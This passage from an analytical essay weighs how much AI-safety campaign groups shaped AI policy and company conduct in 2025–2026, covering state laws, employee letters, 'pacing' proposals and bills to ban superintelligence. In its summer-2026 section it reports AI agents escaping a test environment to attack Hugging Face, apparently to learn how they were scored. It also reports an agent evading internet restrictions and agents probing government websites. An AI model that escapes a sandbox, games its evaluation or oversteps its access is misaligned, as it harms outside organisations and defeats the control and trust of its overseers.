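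The parliamentarians signed ControlAI's own text, so the link between the group and the result is about as direct as it could be. Many of them would probably have said nothing about superintelligence otherwise. ControlAI changed what some parliamentarians were willing to say, but it did not get the law it wanted. Labour had promised regulation before the campaign asked for it, and by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Three lobbyists is a very small staff for such a result, although they were paid professionals, not volunteers.

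### State laws and the attempt to override them

California lets outside organisations formally sponsor bills, so their part in a law is easy to see. A high-school student founded Encode in 2020 as a volunteer network, and it is now a professional organisation. It co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after several AI companies opposed it. Encode then co-sponsored a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's main effect, according to Rodriguez in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, is that the biggest AI companies must report publicly how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

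New York followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought its law closer to California's. Both laws mainly require companies to disclose information, and neither limits how capable a model may be.

Encode does well on the first two tests, because it worked on the idea early and its role is documented. The third is harder to meet, because California might have passed some kind of disclosure law without Encode. Newsom had asked a panel of experts for advice after his veto, and Anthropic endorsed the milder bill.

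The federal government nearly made such laws unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This is called pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

In *The Flood*, Leicht calls the alliance against the provision "almost impossibly broad". It included child-safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, as did Amodei. Groups worried about frontier AI were only one part of the alliance, and volunteers were a small part of those groups. The lopsided vote makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Senators had been discussing a five-year version until the day before, and that compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn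 of Tennessee withdrew her support. She was mainly concerned about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy.

The dispute continued into 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal ones and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws on AI development. According to Leicht, prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that barely mentioned AI safety. One ad ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts that the bill would have passed anyway, but he thinks the campaign may discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. A group can influence policy by blocking a bill, though the bill may contain some of what the group wants.

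### A ban instead of a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, which dropped the six-month limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

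The statement would have reversed the burden of proof by requiring companies to show that superintelligence was safe before building it, whereas the 2023 letter would have let them resume after six months unless governments stopped them. In Beck's terms, the statement demanded a change in the relations of definition. That demand reached Congress within a year, but it again came from a well-funded institute with famous supporters.

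### What happened in the summer of 2026?

In June, before the year's best-known incident, Anthropic published research on AI systems that help build their successors. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that the company also called on the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause in development, because AI might soon improve itself faster than society could manage.

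The break-in at Hugging Face followed in mid-July. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models found an unknown flaw in the test environment, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored.

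OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the week of 20 July. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

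The letter came soon after the break-in, but its organisers had probably started before the disclosure, because collecting more than a thousand signatures from rival companies takes time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) doesn't mention Hugging Face. It argues that companies may soon automate AI research and that competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone, which is close to what Anthropic had written in June. The break-in may have persuaded more people to sign, and it certainly gave journalists a reason to write about the letter.

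The Decoder reports that two outside non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. This is the best evidence that campaigners influenced what AI companies said in 2026, though nobody has published who proposed the letter or chose its wording.

OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain. On the day of the letter, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It paused more work in late September. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions during training, and the Associated Press traced it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI had urgent legal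 and commercial reasons to stop and fix agents that behaved this way, and it would probably have done so even if PauseAI had never existed.

### What changed Amodei's mind?

In January 2026 Amodei was still warning against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, and Semafor reports that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. By 12 September he was calling for a slowdown. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

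Amodei doesn't list protesters among his reasons, and few company heads would. The timing suggests that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay came out, was another influence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon's warning had brought safety concerns into the mainstream. Amodei probably didn't write a long essay with a three-step plan in four days, but Coxon may have affected when he published it. Coxon was also an insider, though many people volunteered for PauseAI after he spoke.

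The essay's first step was a promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check a company's safety practices. The second was coordination between companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, which again points to debate inside the companies. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

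Comparing companies is another way to separate the influence of insiders from that of protesters. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of signatures by employer, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Google had the lowest rate even though protesters had marched past Google DeepMind's London office and gone on hunger strike outside it. Anthropic, which had the highest, had attracted many employees who already worried about AI. The signatures don't show that any company changed its plans, and Google's rate may be lower partly because it employs many people who don't work on AI. Still, the pattern fits differences in staff better than differences in protest.

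### From "pause" to "pace"

The demand changed as it moved between campaigners, companies and Congress.

| Date | Who asked | What they asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4's level |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it has scientific and public support |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | That laboratories consider a coordinated pause |
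| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Tools that would make it possible to pace AI development later |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower progress, without a halt to training |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | A pause until federal rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Laws that make companies wait between models and let regulators block dangerous ones |

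Zvi, who supported the employees' letter, thinks its organisers avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" on purpose. People could sign it whether they wanted to slow down at once or only wanted the option. The signatories' comments support this. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

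In his September essay, Amodei rejected the campaigners' original demand for a pause. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research but a weaker argument about government. The employees complained in their letter that the world still lacked the rules and institutions to slow AI down, and officials could have begun building those in 2023 without studying any model.

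Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but his proposals had become stronger. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wanted regulators to be able to block a model's training, not only its release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. He preferred to stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit computing power, but he did not specify the levels.

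So the companies replaced the campaigners' demand with a weaker one, and then Amodei's version became somewhat stronger. But his plan still lets development continue until a regulator finds a reason to stop it, whereas PauseAI wants development to stop until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who object that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, regulators would often have no firm grounds to block one.

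Amodei's November essay also leaves out the promise that Stop the AI Race wants, which is to pause if all the other companies do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei to say at least whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Authoritarian states would be pausing too in that case, so Amodei's fear that they would overtake democracies wouldn't apply.

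Cobb and Elder's warning about small early concessions applies here. If "pacing" becomes the accepted name for slowing AI, the companies that invented the term will have a large say in what counts as slowing down.

### What did the promises change?

Anthropic did postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to see the delay as a great sacrifice. Diario TI adds that Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said that no particular incident had caused the delay. He also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

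Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but Zvi says they have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry-written draft from October. He says it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. He wants federal rules that states may exceed and regulators with wide powers to block models. Whether Anthropic supports or opposes the next strong bill will show which position it really holds.

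The White House also preferred voluntary promises. Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as a plan for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't slow AI development. It followed the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay, and no published evidence links it to a citizen group. Trump may well have seen it as an easy way to respond to the alarm while avoiding regulation.

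### Bills in Congress

In Congress, campaigners came closer to what they wanted. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also halt development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy those systems.

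The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune them while it lasted. The non-profit Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4. The bill would therefore cover a similar class of models to the 2023 letter, although the threshold may have come from the EU's AI law, which uses the same figure. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

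There is evidence linking campaigners to an American bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI reportedly advised on the bill, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had convinced Casar, who proposed it with Sanders, of the danger. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders at a campaigners' conference, the Pro-Human Assembly, eight days before the announcement. But current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped by endorsing the bill, and news reports gave their statements prominence. Sanders had also criticised the technology industry for years, and in March he had proposed halting data centre construction.

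Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill stayed in committee. Democrats then won both in the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Rodriguez mentions several other proposals in Congress to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

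The election was not a vote on frontier AI. Landes makes the same point in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* about the local votes against data centres, which mostly concerned local costs. Leicht observed before the election that heavy industry spending had led some candidates to avoid the subject. Ansari and Sanders can argue that the new majority should act on superintelligence, but the result doesn't show that voters asked it to.

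### Popular, but how important?

Polls have found majorities for slowing AI since before PauseAI existed, so the group can't have created the early majority. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. YouGov first told them that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a pause, which probably raised support.

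The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before it released its statement on superintelligence. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute has an obvious interest in that result, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked a milder question in a British survey cited by Transformer, and 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

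Politicians have started to quote figures like these. In a column in October, Sanders wrote that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73 per cent fear it could threaten humanity's survival. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the column, does not give the sample or question wording for either figure. The first figure is weak evidence of support for a pause, because people who want faster AI development can also want safeguards.

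None of these polls measures salience. David Shor's September 2026 figures ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, which suggests that few Americans would yet change their vote over it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that wants more people to work on AI risk, also says that large majorities want AI developed more carefully but don't consider the subject extremely important. It recommends writing to representatives and talking to friends, which volunteers can do without much money. Salience rose in September after Coxon's resignation, so campaigners have yet to show that they can cause such a rise themselves.

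### Did the groups matter?

The first argument that citizen groups made a difference is that they were prepared. For three years after the first letter, companies trained larger models while volunteers kept telling journalists and politicians that a pause was possible. When agents broke into Hugging Face, anyone who wanted to respond already had a demand to adopt, as Birkland's work on focusing events would suggest. Sanders and Casar adopted it almost unchanged. Small organisations are also named in connection with several of the important steps. Encode is linked to the California law and the employees' letter, and ControlAI to the British campaign and, reportedly, the American bill.

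Supporters could add that PauseAI made Amodei look moderate, because a plan to "pace" AI seems cautious beside a demand to stop it and might have seemed extreme otherwise. This is plausible, but the experiments by Simpson and colleagues give it little support, since moderates in them benefited from radical tactics but not from radical demands.

Sceptics can point out that nearly everything the companies did has a simpler explanation, in which a few hundred people marching past an office made hardly any difference. The companies' own researchers saw AI speeding up AI research, and then their agents attacked other organisations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between his warning and that sale. A reputation for caution might have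 appealed to investors and business customers. A coordinated slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead.

The sceptics seem to be right about the companies' conduct, but there is a stronger case that the groups have influenced legislation. Most of the documented influence came from Encode and ControlAI, which are professional organisations. Some of their staff and supporters may have joined through volunteer campaigns, and many of the worried employees had read the same books and blogs as PauseAI's members. Ideas that spread this way leave few records, so volunteers may have had more effect than anyone can demonstrate.

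The table scores the groups' record up to December 2026 on the five levels of influence. The last column shows the confidence in how much the groups contributed to each change, not in whether the change happened.

| Level | What changed | Part played by professional campaigns | Part played by volunteer groups | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Frontier AI risk became major news and rose in salience | Moderate, mostly through the 2023 letters | Small | Medium |
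| Terms of debate | Heads of AI companies discuss slowing down | Moderate | Perhaps some | Low |
| Procedure | Bills to pause frontier AI and ban superintelligence | Large | Small | Medium |
| Commitment | State disclosure laws, company pledges, the White House accord | Large for the California law, small for the rest | None shown | Medium |
| Conduct | OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay, evaluators inside both companies | None shown | None shown | Fairly high |

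The judgement about the terms of debate is the least certain, because the companies changed their language in private before they changed it in public. Drafts of the employees' letter, or messages between its organisers, could show whether somebody proposed "pace" as an answer to "pause". If somebody did, the volunteers deserve more credit than they get here. The judgement about conduct is more certain, because the incidents were reason enough for OpenAI to stop work, and Anthropic had argued for a slowdown based on its own research.
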